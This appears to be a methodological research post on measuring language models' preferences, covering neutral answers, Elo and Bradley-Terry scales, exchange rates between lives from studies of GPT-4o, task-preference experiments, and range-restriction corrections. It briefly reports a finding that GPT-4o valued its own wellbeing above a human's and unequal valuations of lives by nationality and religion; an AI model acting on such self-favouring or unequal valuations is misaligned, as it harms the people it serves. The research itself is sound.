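Corrections can make bunching worse. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) adjusts for a model's tendency to output certain numbers regardless of content. In one of its tests, most models gave a 3 to most samples, although the most common correct score was 4. The models had no such tendency towards 3, so the adjustment made a 3 even more likely.

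All these adjustments change the distribution of the ratings, but they help only if the model's answers contain differences that the original scale did not capture. The way to check is to test whether the adjusted ratings agree with an outside measure.

### Neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. Stated and revealed rankings generally agreed better when models could answer "equal" or "it depends" about their stated values. The researchers also tried allowing these answers in the dilemmas.

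To measure stated preferences, 1,200 questions asked the models to compare every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings. Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "it depends". In the dilemmas that measured revealed preferences, the Llama models still tended to pick a side, while versions of Mistral-3-8B stayed neutral in nearly every case.

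The researchers dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values by the decisive ones. They then compared three designs:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about .2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about .7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
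| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Whether LLaMA's stated values predict its behaviour seems to depend on whether the questionnaire has an option for "it depends".

#### Was it noise?

Mahajan and colleagues interpret the rise as the result of removing weak signals. In their view, dropping the arbitrary forced answers reveals an existing hierarchy.

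If the true correlation and the reliability of the revealed ranking stayed the same, the attenuation formula implies that a rise from .2 to .7 requires the reliability of the stated ranking to increase by a factor of $(0.7/0.2)^2$, or about 12. Since reliability can't exceed 1, it would have been .08 or less with forced choices, and LLaMA's original ranking of the 16 values would have been almost entirely noise.

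That is hard to believe of a ranking based on so many questions, but with only 16 values the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals run from roughly −.3 to .6 for the first correlation and .3 to .9 for the second. If the real increase is smaller, much less noise would be enough to explain it. LLaMA is also the example the researchers chose to highlight, and highlighted examples tend to show larger effects than average.

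#### Or a different quantity?

On the second reading, the new procedure measures something else. "It depends" can be a considered answer. For example, a model's answers may reflect the view that privacy matters more than creativity in most situations, but that the conflict between privacy and protection has no general solution. Dropping the comparison between privacy and protection leaves only conflicts that the model ranks in the abstract. Abstract rankings may well predict concrete decisions best in those same conflicts.

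Dropping neutral answers also changes what a win rate means. If a model gives decisive answers about creativity only when the alternative is a value it ranks low, creativity gets a high win rate from a few easy comparisons. A model with 98% neutral answers has 24 decisive answers left, or three per value. The designs are also not fully comparable, because the forced questions follow an earlier protocol and seem to have had different wordings.

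The results of the third design, which also allowed neutral options in the dilemmas, do not easily fit the simplest version of the noise explanation. If neutral options only filtered out noise, the correlation should have risen further, but it fell. Mahajan and colleagues explain that too few decisive choices remained to rank the values. This is probably right for the models that chose neutral most often, and it means that the near-zero correlations are not evidence that stated and revealed values are unrelated.

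They also told the models to follow their own stated rankings in the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the two rankings closer, and it pushed them further apart in the Claude models. If the filtered ranking were the hierarchy behind a model's decisions, one might expect stating it to help. But an instruction with 16 ranked principles is hard to apply, and earlier research found that such instructions are less effective the more values they contain, so the result is only weak evidence against this.

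Both explanations are probably partly right. Arbitrary forced answers must add some noise, given how often models preferred not to choose. But an increase as large as LLaMA's probably also reflects which comparisons were kept. The existing data may be enough to separate the two effects. One could recompute the correlation from the original forced answers, using only the pairs that the model later decided when it was free not to. If the correlation rises to about .7, arbitrary answers to the other pairs were lowering it. If it stays near .2, offering neutral options changed the model's answers.

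Keeping the neutral answers would also help. Mahajan and colleagues drop them to avoid ties in the ranking, but each value appears in 150 stated comparisons, so counting a neutral answer as half a win for each side would rarely produce an exact tie unless a model was neutral almost throughout. The half wins would pull win rates towards 50%, as position bias does, but every value's win rate would be based on the same opponents.

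### Keeping the scale informative

#### Answer probabilities

The most direct remedy for one-sided choices is to read the probabilities a model assigns to "A" and "B" instead of sampling one answer. Probabilities of 97% and 99.9% usually lead to the same answer, but they correspond to gaps of about 600 and 1,200 Elo points.

In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight judge models compare answers from 55 chatbots, then checked the resulting Elo ratings against ratings from human votes. When each comparison counted as a win, a loss or a tie, the rankings closely matched the human ones, with rank correlations of .87 to .98. But the ratings were off by an average of 46 points because narrow wins counted as much as clear ones, which stretched the scale. Replacing the verdicts with probabilities derived from the judges' scores reduced the average error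 to 18 points and hardly changed the rankings.

Kargi and Salinas needed human votes to convert score differences into probabilities. A model's own preferences have no such outside standard. The nearest substitute is to check whether options with a stated probability of 80% win 80% of the time when the model answers repeatedly.

The probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to eight small models' judgements of summaries, once using the probabilities and once using only the preferred option. Averaged over four criteria, the scores based only on the preferred option agreed better with human ratings for six of the eight models, though often by a small margin. When the researchers pooled all eight models, the scores based on probabilities agreed better (a rank correlation of .49 instead of .47).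 They explain that if a model's probabilities don't fit any single set of scores, their exact sizes add noise.

Many closed models don't reveal these probabilities. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of "A" is close to 100% once it has written an argument for A, so researchers still have to sample many separate arguments. Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Qian and colleagues do, compresses them in the same way as averaging choices.

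#### Closer pairings and anchors

Researchers can also avoid one-sided comparisons by pairing options that are closer together. Suppose a model prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The gaps add up to 763 points, so C should beat A about once in 82 comparisons. In 50 direct comparisons, C would probably never win, and the gap between A and C would then have no finite estimate. Researchers can easily get a finite estimate by comparing A with B and B with C, then adding the two gaps.

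Estimating a large gap by adding up smaller ones works only if there are options in between and the gaps are additive, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The errors in the smaller gaps also add up. The method doesn't help with a model that answers deterministically, because even its closest comparisons are one-sided.

Comparing every option with a few fixed anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested this for rankings of language models and found that middling models made the best anchors, while the strongest and weakest made the worst. Nearly every model loses to a very strong anchor and beats a very weak one, so the results barely distinguish the models being ranked. A bad anchor lowered the correlation with human rankings by up to .30 and the correlation with the all-pairs ranking by up to .19.

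A delightful task or a harmful request is therefore a poor anchor for measuring preferences. A single middling anchor may still leave both ends of the scale saturated, so several anchors at different levels are safer. Choosing them requires a rough ranking beforehand, and if the model's preferences contain cycles, different anchors can give different rankings.

#### Ties as data

Finally, the scoring model can treat ties as a separate outcome. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Davidson, together with a term for the order of presentation. If A comes first and $\delta$ is the advantage of the first position, let $d = s_A - s_B + \delta$. The probability that A wins is then

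$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + \nu\,e^{-d/2}}$$

Here $\nu$ is the general tendency to declare a tie. The probability of a tie has the same denominator, with $\nu\,e^{-d/2}$ as its numerator.

If $\nu$ is 1 and there is no position bias, two equal options tie a third of the time. If one option wins nine times as often as the other, they tie 23% of the time, and if it wins 81 times as often, they tie 10% of the time. In that last case the weaker option wins only about 1% of comparisons, so it may never win in 50 comparisons, but there should be around five ties. If it never wins, the ties still allow a finite estimate of the gap, which wins and losses alone would not.

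The statistical model assumes that ties become rarer as the gap between scores grows. That makes sense for "both are equal", but much less for "it depends", which a language model may give just as often when it has a strong view in each of several situations. Researchers should record the two answers separately and check whether each becomes rarer for pairs whose scores are far apart. If "it depends" does not become rarer, counting it as a tie would pull the scores together for a reason unrelated to weak preferences.

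## Comparing the sizes of preferences on a compressed scale

Researchers also use preference scores to say how large a model's preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. As long as the order stays right, flattening the scale doesn't change a rank correlation, but it can make a statement like this badly wrong.

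### Order, gaps and ratios

Some claims about preferences ask much more of the scores than others:

| Claim | What has to be correct | Changes to the scores that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers A to B | The order | Any change that keeps the order |
| The gap between A and B exceeds the gap between C and D | The relative sizes of the gaps | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one |
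| A is worth n times as much as B | The gaps and the zero point | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Suppose tasks A, B, C and D have scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1. The gap between A and B is 2, and the gap between C and D is 1. Taking logarithms keeps the order, but the gaps become 0.51 and 0.69, so the second is now larger. Adding 5 to every score keeps the gaps, but A's score is now 1.7 times D's instead of 5 times. Ratios depend on where zero is set, which is why 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as 10.

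Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian scores have no natural zero, because only the differences between them affect the predicted choices. So a score twice as high doesn't mean that a model likes one task twice as much as another.

Bradley-Terry scores support one kind of ratio. If a model picks A over B nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and statisticians say that A has nine times the "worth" of B. *UtilityBench* (2026) uses such ratios to set the penalty for a wrong answer on each test item. The comparisons don't determine the overall unit, so the benchmark explicitly sets the penalty for a mistake on the median item at twice the reward for a correct answer. But worth in this sense describes only the odds of a choice, so the ratio doesn't imply that the model would give up nine Bs for one A.

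Researchers can check a claim about gaps without a formula for choice probabilities by offering the model a choice between two coin flips, one between A and D and the other between B and C. If the model values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, it should prefer the first coin flip exactly when the gap between A and B exceeds the gap between C and D.

In a related test, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles and compared them with the average utilities of the gambles' outcomes. The error fell as models became more capable, with a correlation of −.87 between the error and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. But the smallest errors in its plot are about 0.3, on a scale where utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, so the test supports comparisons of large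 gaps better than comparisons of small ones.

### Choice noise as the unit

Both statistical models measure gaps relative to the randomness in a language model's choices. If two language models prefer A to B equally strongly, the one that chooses more randomly gets a smaller gap.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* writes this out. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of two options to the model, then

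$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,(V_A - V_B)$$

Here $\kappa$ is larger when random disturbances are smaller, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds without changing the model itself. For a model that answers directly with a letter, a 90% preference becomes a 75% preference, and the gap shrinks from 382 to 191 Elo points.

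Choices between two options can't separate $\kappa$ from the difference in value, because only their product affects the data. Wang and colleagues find that more capable models have stronger preferences, but this may be because the differences in value are larger for those models, because they choose less randomly, or both.

One could argue that a language model's preferences have no strength beyond its choice probabilities. A large gap between two preference scores would then mean only that the model chooses consistently, and would be little evidence of what it would give up to get the option it prefers.

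This problem does not affect some comparisons within a model. Suppose a model values a gamble at $\mu - \beta R$, where $\mu$ is its expected payoff, $R$ is its risk, and $\beta$ is the model's aversion to risk. If the model chooses more randomly, the estimated effects of payoff and risk shrink by the same factor, so their ratio still gives the right $\beta$. Halving every gap is a linear rescaling, so it also leaves correlations unchanged.

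A higher win rate guarantees a larger gap between means only if the noise is the same for all the options. In a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, two options whose means are 1 apart give an 84% preference if their variances sum to 1, but two whose means are 1.5 apart give only a 77% preference if their variances sum to 4. A researcher who compares win rates and one who compares means would then disagree about which preference is larger.

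### Large gaps can shrink more than small ones

Position bias that affects a fixed share of answers shrinks large utility gaps proportionally more than small ones, which changes the ratio between them. The table compares a 95% preference with a 70% preference, first without bias and then with 60% of answers depending only on position. The Thurstonian rows are calculated assuming equal variances, in units of the combined standard deviation of the two utilities.

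| | Gap for the 95% preference | Gap for the 70% preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no bias | 2.94 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Thurstonian, no bias | 1.64 | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, with bias | 0.75 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| Thurstonian, with bias | 0.47 | 0.20 | 2.3 |

The claim that one preference is three and a half times as large as another therefore depends partly on the formula and the position bias. The larger gap is sure to stay larger only if the bias is the same for both pairs.

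Unusable answers can shrink gaps in the same way. When Zhou and Ackerman fitted their utilities, they counted an answer as half a vote for each option if they couldn't tell which one the model chose. If 40% of the answers about a pair are unusable, a 95% preference among the rest becomes 77%. This method keeps all the data, but it makes a model that often refuses to choose look closer to indifferent than its choices suggest. Questions about whose life to save seem especially likely to cause refusals.

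### Exchange rates between lives

"Ten lives for one" is a ratio of numbers of lives, which have a natural zero, so utility doesn't need one. To estimate the ratio, a researcher only has to find the quantities between which the model is indifferent, and in principle these depend only on the order of its preferences.

In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000, and $10,000 over a car. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first, which they interpret as indifference. The choices alone show that the point of indifference lies between $1,000 and $10,000, without measuring any gaps between preference scores.

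For lives, they use a less direct method. Each outcome is a number of units of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country. They fit a Thurstonian utility to each outcome, then fit a curve for each good $X$ against the logarithm of the quantity $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The slope $a_X$ is the sensitivity to numbers, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their curves give the same utility. If both goods have the slope $a$, this happens when

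$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = \exp\left(\frac{b_Y - b_X}{a}\right)$$

Multiplying all the utilities by a constant changes $a$ and the difference in $b$ by the same factor, so the exchange rate stays the same. The rate would therefore still be right for a model that is more random about everything.

With this method, the researchers found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

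#### Small errors become large factors

The exponential makes the rates very sensitive to the utilities. An error of $e$ in the gap $b_Y - b_X$ multiplies the rate by $\exp(e/a)$:

| Slope a | Utility gap behind a rate of 10 to 1 | Share of choices for the favoured group at equal numbers | Effect of an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 88% | Factor of 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | Factor of 7.4 |

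The third column assumes that the variances of the two utilities sum to 1.

A rate of 10 to 1 can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak sensitivity to numbers. The model in the second row would choose to save ten people over one person from the same group only 59% of the time. It is nearly indifferent to both nationality and numbers, so it would be misleading to describe it as willing to sacrifice ten people for one.

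A preference of that size is also hard to detect in a single pair. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, and a simulated model that answered at random chose its more frequent answer 58.7% of the time on average. The rate has to be estimated from many pairs together, which makes the fitted curves important.

Knowing the slopes, or at least the unit, would help. The paper describes its utilities as roughly between −3 and 3, which would fit scores standardised to a spread of 1, but it doesn't state a rule for fixing the scale. The unit doesn't affect the rates themselves, but it does affect the paper's quality check, which excludes a good if the mean squared error around its curve is above 0.05. If all the utilities were half as large, the same data would have a quarter of the error, and more goods would pass.

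A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to typical deviations of 0.22, but averaging over quantities reduces their effect on the exchange rate. With ten quantities per good and independent deviations, the gap between two curves would have an error of about 0.1. This would change the exchange rate by a factor of 1.2 if the curves have a slope of 0.5, and by a factor of 2.7 if the slope is 0.1.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose utility is $0.5 \ln N$ for $N$ lives in one country and $0.4 \ln N + 1$ for $N$ lives in another. One life in the second country is then worth about 7.4 in the first, but a thousand lives in the second are worth about 1,860, or 1.9 each.

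Some of the published rates also lie far outside the data. For the wellbeing of particular people, the quantities run from about 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. The largest quantity is about 100 times the smallest, so the researchers can't have observed a point of indifference at a rate above 100 to 1. Yet the axis for these rates runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Rates near the lower end depend on the curves continuing in the same way far beyond the quantities in the questions.

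#### What happens when the question changes

One critic reran the published code and then repeated the experiment with the trade-off stated explicitly. Each option originally described people being saved from a terminal illness, and the critic added that the people in the other group would die.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Trade-off spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
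| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups the critic listed stayed in the same order, with Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States, but the rates moved much closer to 1. A shift of 0.65 in the utility gap would be enough to lower a rate from 6.2 to 1.7 if the slope is 0.5, and a shift of 0.13 would be enough if the slope is 0.1.

The critic suspects that models read the original question as asking which piece of news they would rather hear. A report that someone survived a disease may also indicate how common the disease is in that country, so preferring one report to another isn't the same as valuing one life more.

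The paper's first author replied that the prompts do ask about states of the world relative to a baseline. He said that spelling out the deaths describes different states, whose utilities should differ somewhat. He also said that the rates were nearly identical when the team repeated the experiment, and that adding "who would otherwise die" to the description barely changed them. But he agreed that a model has no single utility function, and reported that letting models reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1.

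The researchers' case is stronger than some of the criticism suggests, and it would be wrong to dismiss preferences like GPT-4o's as noise. GPT-4o's utilities closely follow a logarithmic curve, although nothing in the method forces them to. Mazeika and colleagues also report that its fitted utilities predict 92.0% of its choices in pairs they held back, compared with 50.3% for the model that answered at random.

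Their robustness checks are less reassuring about the exchange rates. The utilities correlate highly across languages, small changes in wording and different option labels. But the exchange rates depend on small gaps between similar outcomes, and these gaps can change with little effect on Pearson's $r$ because the paper's outcomes range so widely, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Comparing the rates themselves across wordings would be a better check.

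The reply about states of the world is reasonable, but it narrows what the rates mean. They may describe how GPT-4o evaluates reports of people being saved. The claim that it is "willing to trade off" lives is about what it would do if it could save only one group, and the version that states this choice explicitly gives much smaller differences.

In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found only one that was approximately egalitarian across race and sex. Unequal rates are therefore not unique to GPT-4o, but because the method was similar, this result can't show whether a different question would produce rates of similar size.

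The order of preferences isn't always stable either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. It therefore fits separate utilities in each context, using 50 outcomes, and tests whether the exchange rates also shift. Zhou and Ackerman add a check on whether saving more members of the same group gets a higher utility. If it doesn't, neither the slope nor the exchange rate has a sensible interpretation.

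### Twelve tasks, alone and in pairs

The follow-up to Anthropic's earlier welfare experiments found a similar contrast between the order and the size of preferences for tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among twelve tasks. Ten came from Anthropic's report on Claude 4, namely the five tasks Claude Opus 4 had preferred most and the five it had preferred least. These included designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

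The two models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced them to pick one option. The author fitted Bradley-Terry scores and set the score of "Do nothing" to zero. Each task's score had the same sign for both models in both formats, but the sizes often differed substantially.

Missing data explain part of the difference between formats. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, so the scores for those tasks were very uncertain. But for some tasks the confidence intervals didn't overlap, which suggests that the format itself also affects the scores. The author speculates that free text lets a model reason more before it decides.

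Another possible explanation is a change in choice noise. If the only difference were that a model chose more randomly in one format, all its scores in that format would shrink by the same factor. Plotted against the scores from the other format, they would lie on a straight line through "Do nothing". Scatter around the line, or a curve, would mean that some preferences had changed relative to others.

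The study also asked the models to choose between sequences of two tasks, but only in the structured format. If liking is additive, a sequence's score should equal the sum of the two tasks' scores. This prediction makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero, because adding 5 to every score would raise the sum by 10 but the sequence's score by only 5.

The scores of the sequences rose with the sums, though not perfectly. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line predicted scores that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of more neutral tasks. Saturation at the bottom of the scale could cause this, or a second harmful request may really add little once the first has made a sequence unacceptable.

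Haiku's results are harder to reconcile with additive scores. It rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If scores added, two tasks that are each better than nothing would be better still together. Haiku may prefer one task to none but none to two, or it may interpret "Do nothing" differently when the alternative has two parts. A correlation between summed scores and sequence scores is not enough to establish that scores add, because the line relating them would also need a slope of 1 and pass through zero.

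### What an opt-out option can and cannot fix

When "Do nothing" is given a score of zero, a positive score means that the model would rather do the task than do nothing, and a negative score means the opposite. Without such an option, a researcher can't tell a model that likes all its tasks from one that dislikes them all if the score differences between tasks are the same for both models.

The meaning of zero then depends on how the model understands the option. Training to be helpful may make a model avoid doing nothing even if it has no interest in the task, which would raise every other score. "Do nothing", "end the conversation" and "let someone else do it" could each give a different zero. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the comparisons between models in *Utility Engineering*. Each outcome is good or bad relative to a state of the world that the prompt doesn't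 specify. A model that believes doctors have already cured cancer may assign little utility to the news that they have.

Noise in the opt-out option's score also shifts every task's score relative to it by the same amount. This doesn't affect the gaps between tasks or their correlation with anything else, but it can greatly distort the ratios between their scores. Suppose two tasks are 100 and 50 Elo points above doing nothing, and the score for doing nothing is 49 points too high, which is the standard error with 50 comparisons at even odds. The tasks then appear to be 51 and 1 points above it, so their ratio is 51 instead of 2. Comparing the opt-out option more often than any single task is worthwhile because it reduces this error.

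More comparisons don't help with saturation. If a harmful request always loses to doing nothing, its distance below zero remains unknown.

Scores remain compressed even when the zero point is measured well. Each score is then a gap measured from doing nothing, so position bias distorts the ratio of two scores as it does any other ratio of gaps.

An opt-out option doesn't fix the unit either. If one model's scores are twice as far from zero as another's, the first model may just choose less randomly. A second fixed point would help, as the boiling point of water does for temperature. One could divide each task's distance from doing nothing by the same distance for a standard task that both models like. This removes a difference in choice noise, but it assumes that both models like the standard task equally, which is the kind of claim the comparison was meant to test.

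Dollar values don't depend on how randomly a model chooses, but they may depend on how the question is asked. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests this with flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms. It gives a model a description of what a person wants, asks about the items in several ways, and checks whether one set of dollar values can account for all the average answers. The paper reports that the answers are not consistent. These are judgements about a person's preferences, not the model's own, but the same check would be useful for exchange rates. If different questions imply different prices, a researcher can report the range of prices instead of choosing one.

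## Correcting a correlation for restricted range and noise

Researchers who know how much their choice of tasks narrowed the range of preference scores can run the formula for restriction backwards and estimate the correlation across the whole reference pool. If $r'$ is the correlation among the tasks they studied and $u$ is the spread ratio, the estimate for the pool is

$$R = \frac{r'/u}{\sqrt{1 - r'^2 + r'^2/u^2}}$$

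In the earlier example, judges' ratings correlated .29 with preference among tasks whose scores had 0.40 times the pool's spread. Dividing .29 by 0.40 gives .725. The square root in the correction formula is 1.20, and dividing .725 by 1.20 recovers the original correlation of .60.

A rearranged version makes it clearer what the correction does:

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}} = \frac{1}{u} \cdot \frac{r'}{\sqrt{1 - r'^2}}$$

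Each fraction with a square root divides the spread in ratings that preference accounts for by the scatter around the line. Among the selected tasks, the spread was 2.4 points and the scatter was 8, a ratio of 0.3. The correction multiplies this by 2.5 to get the pool's ratio of 0.75, or 6 points to 8. The correction assumes that the line stays straight, with the same scatter around it, in the part of the pool that nobody studied.

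### What the correction costs

With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around .29 runs from .10 to .46. Applying the formula to both ends gives an interval of .24 to .79 for the pool. If the researchers had drawn 100 tasks at random from the pool and found a correlation of .60, the interval would have been .46 to .71. They would need more than 400 tasks from the narrow set to get an equally precise estimate.

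The correction also can't make an undetectable relation detectable. It leaves a correlation of zero at zero however small $u$ is, so an interval that included zero before the correction still includes it afterwards. For example, an observed correlation of .10 among 100 tasks becomes .24, with an interval from −.24 to .60, so reporting the .24 alone would be misleading.

These intervals treat $u$ as known, which understates the uncertainty. If the researchers know only that $u$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the interval of .24 to .79 widens to .20 to .87.

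Allen and Dunbar, in *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection*, simulated how much corrected correlations vary from sample to sample when selection acts on a third variable. In one set of simulations, the true correlation was .25 and each sample had 100 selected cases. The corrected correlations were less precise when selection was stricter. Their standard deviation was .09 when selection kept 90% of the cases, .10 when it kept half, and .18 when it kept a tenth.

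If nobody has measured the pool's spread, researchers can try to infer it from the selected cases. Alexander, Hanges and Alliger propose one such method in *Correcting for Restriction of Range in Both X and Y*. Any such method must assume a shape for the missing part of the distribution. That is risky for task preferences, because harmful tasks can form a separate cluster that can't be inferred from the harmless ones.

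### Removing noise from both measures

To correct for noise, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of } x \times \text{reliability of } y}}$$

With reliabilities of .80 and .50, an observed correlation of .38 becomes .60 after correction. The confidence interval widens by the same factor. For 100 tasks, it runs from .20 to .54 before the correction and from .31 to .85 after it, even if the reliabilities are exactly right.

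The corrected correlation is sometimes greater than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. One cause is chance variation in the observed correlation. If the two measures have reliabilities of .60 and .70, the observed correlation can be at most about .65 on average. But if the true correlation is .95, a study with 30 tasks can easily get an observed correlation above .65, which makes the corrected value greater than 1.

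Shared noise is a more serious cause, because the formula assumes that noise in one measure is unrelated to noise in the other. Hung's comparison of question formats is an extreme case. If differences between formats count as noise, the reliability of a single format is at most .30. But two of the formats correlated .99, and dividing .99 by .30 gives 3.3. The two formats clearly shared most of the variation that was counted as noise. Some researchers round such results down to 1, which hides the problem. A smaller overcorrection of the same kind could go unnoticed because it would produce a believable value, such as .80.

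### How the options were selected

A study with both restricted range and noise needs both corrections, but the combined correction isn't simply the product of the two. *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives the right order for applying them, which depends on how the sample was selected.

Suppose researchers keep only tasks with high measured scores and then use those same scores in the correlation. A task with a low real score is kept only if noise raised its measured score, while a task with a high real score can be kept even if noise lowered it. Noise and real scores are therefore negatively correlated among the selected tasks (−.47 in an example from Hunter and colleagues), and reliability in the usual sense no longer exists. The researchers have to correct for the restriction first and then for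 noise in the scores, using the reliability in the full pool.

If they select by some other criterion, such as topic, noise in the scores has no influence on which tasks get in, and the real spread falls by more than the measured spread. Hunter and colleagues calculate the ratio of the real spreads as

$$u_T = \sqrt{\frac{u^2 - (1 - \text{reliability in the pool})}{\text{reliability in the pool}}}$$

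Here the researchers first remove the noise, using the reliability in the selected set, and then undo the restriction with $u_T$ instead of $u$.

The difference can be large. For example, the observed correlation might be .30, with a measured spread ratio of 0.50 and reliabilities of .70 for the outcome in the selected set and .90 for the scores in the pool. With indirect selection, the reliability of the scores falls to .60 in the selected set, and $u_T$ is 0.41.

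| Step | Selected by measured score | Selected by another criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise in the outcome | .36 | .36 |
| Remove noise in the scores, using .60 | – | .46 |
| Undo the restriction | .61 | .79 |
| Remove noise in the scores, using .90 | .64 | – |

In the left column, removing all the noise before undoing the restriction would give .63 instead of .64, so the order hardly matters here. Using a reliability from the wrong group causes a larger error. In the right column, using .90 instead of .60 would give .71 instead of .79.

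Researchers who select tasks by their scores can use the right column instead of the left if they ask the model about the selected tasks again. The noise in the new answers is independent of the selection.

#### When selection affects the outcome directly

The indirect correction assumes that selection affects the outcome only through the real preference scores. Hunter and colleagues say that if this is false, the formula will generally correct too little, but that it is still more accurate than the direct formula in simulations. *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) also found it more accurate than the direct formula on simulated data.

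That reassurance applies to hiring, where the qualities that impress an employer usually go with better work, but not to every study of models. In an earlier example, a model preferred difficult tasks but did worse on them. Preference and quality correlated .30 in the pool and .65 among tasks of similar difficulty. The preference scores of those similar tasks had 0.89 times the pool's spread, so even without any noise, the indirect correction would raise .65 to .69, further from the correct value of .30.

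A better method is available if the researchers know the variable $z$ on which they selected. With $m = 1/u_z^2 - 1$, where $u_z$ is the spread ratio of that variable, the correlation in the pool is

$$R_{xy} = \frac{r'_{xy} + m\,r'_{xz}\,r'_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 + m\,r'^2_{xz})(1 + m\,r'^2_{yz})}}$$

In the example, $u_z$ is 0.40, so $m$ is 5.25. Among the selected tasks, difficulty correlates .225 with preference and −.225 with quality, and the formula gives .30. Hunter and colleagues point out that employers' records rarely contain the data this formula needs. Researchers who choose tasks for a model can get these data more easily, because they can score the tasks they dropped as well as those they kept.

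### Ability tests and the missing applicants

Personnel psychologists have used these corrections for decades, and a dispute among them shows how much the result can depend on $u$. They call the correlation between a hiring test and job performance the test's validity. An influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter gave cognitive ability tests a validity of .51. The figure came from studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery, where the average observed correlation was .28. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raised it to .36, and then correcting for restricted range raised it to .51.

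Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reject the last step. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the spread among employees from all the jobs combined as the applicant spread for each job, which gave a spread ratio of 0.67. But the firms hadn't used the test to hire these people, so any restriction was indirect. If a firm hires the top 30% of applicants by interviews that correlate .50 with ability, the spread of ability only falls to 0.90 of its original size. A ratio of 0.67 would require very strict selection on something that correlates at least .80 with the test. A later set of 264 similar studies had a ratio of 0.94.

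Sackett and colleagues found the same problem in a European review of 120 studies of ability tests, which obtained spread ratios for only 20 of the studies and applied their average, 0.62, to all 120. This correction and the one for noise together raised the correlation from .29 to .62. But 78% of the studies had tested existing employees, for whom restriction was probably much weaker.

Guessing $u$ from the share of applicants accepted doesn't work well either. Across 174 US colleges, which accepted 62% of applicants on average, the spread of SAT scores among enrolled students was 0.83 times the spread among applicants. If the colleges had selected on the SAT alone, the ratio would have been 0.65. Similarly, keeping the easier half of a task list narrows the spread of preference scores much less than keeping the half that the model likes best, unless difficulty and preference are almost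 perfectly correlated.

Sackett and colleagues corrected only for noise in the performance ratings when they had no trustworthy spread ratio. They combined several sets of studies and put the validity of ability tests at .31 instead of .51, which lowers the share of performance variance the tests account for from 26% to 10%. Even extreme selection on something that correlates .50 with ability would raise the estimate only to .34. They accept the formula but dispute the numbers that other researchers put into it.

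#### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that strong indirect restriction is more common than this. They think the basis for hiring could well correlate .90 with the test, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also say that Sackett and colleagues' correction method understates the effect of restriction. *It takes more than meta analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that ability has long been a standard basis for hiring, so many of the employees had probably already passed some ability test.

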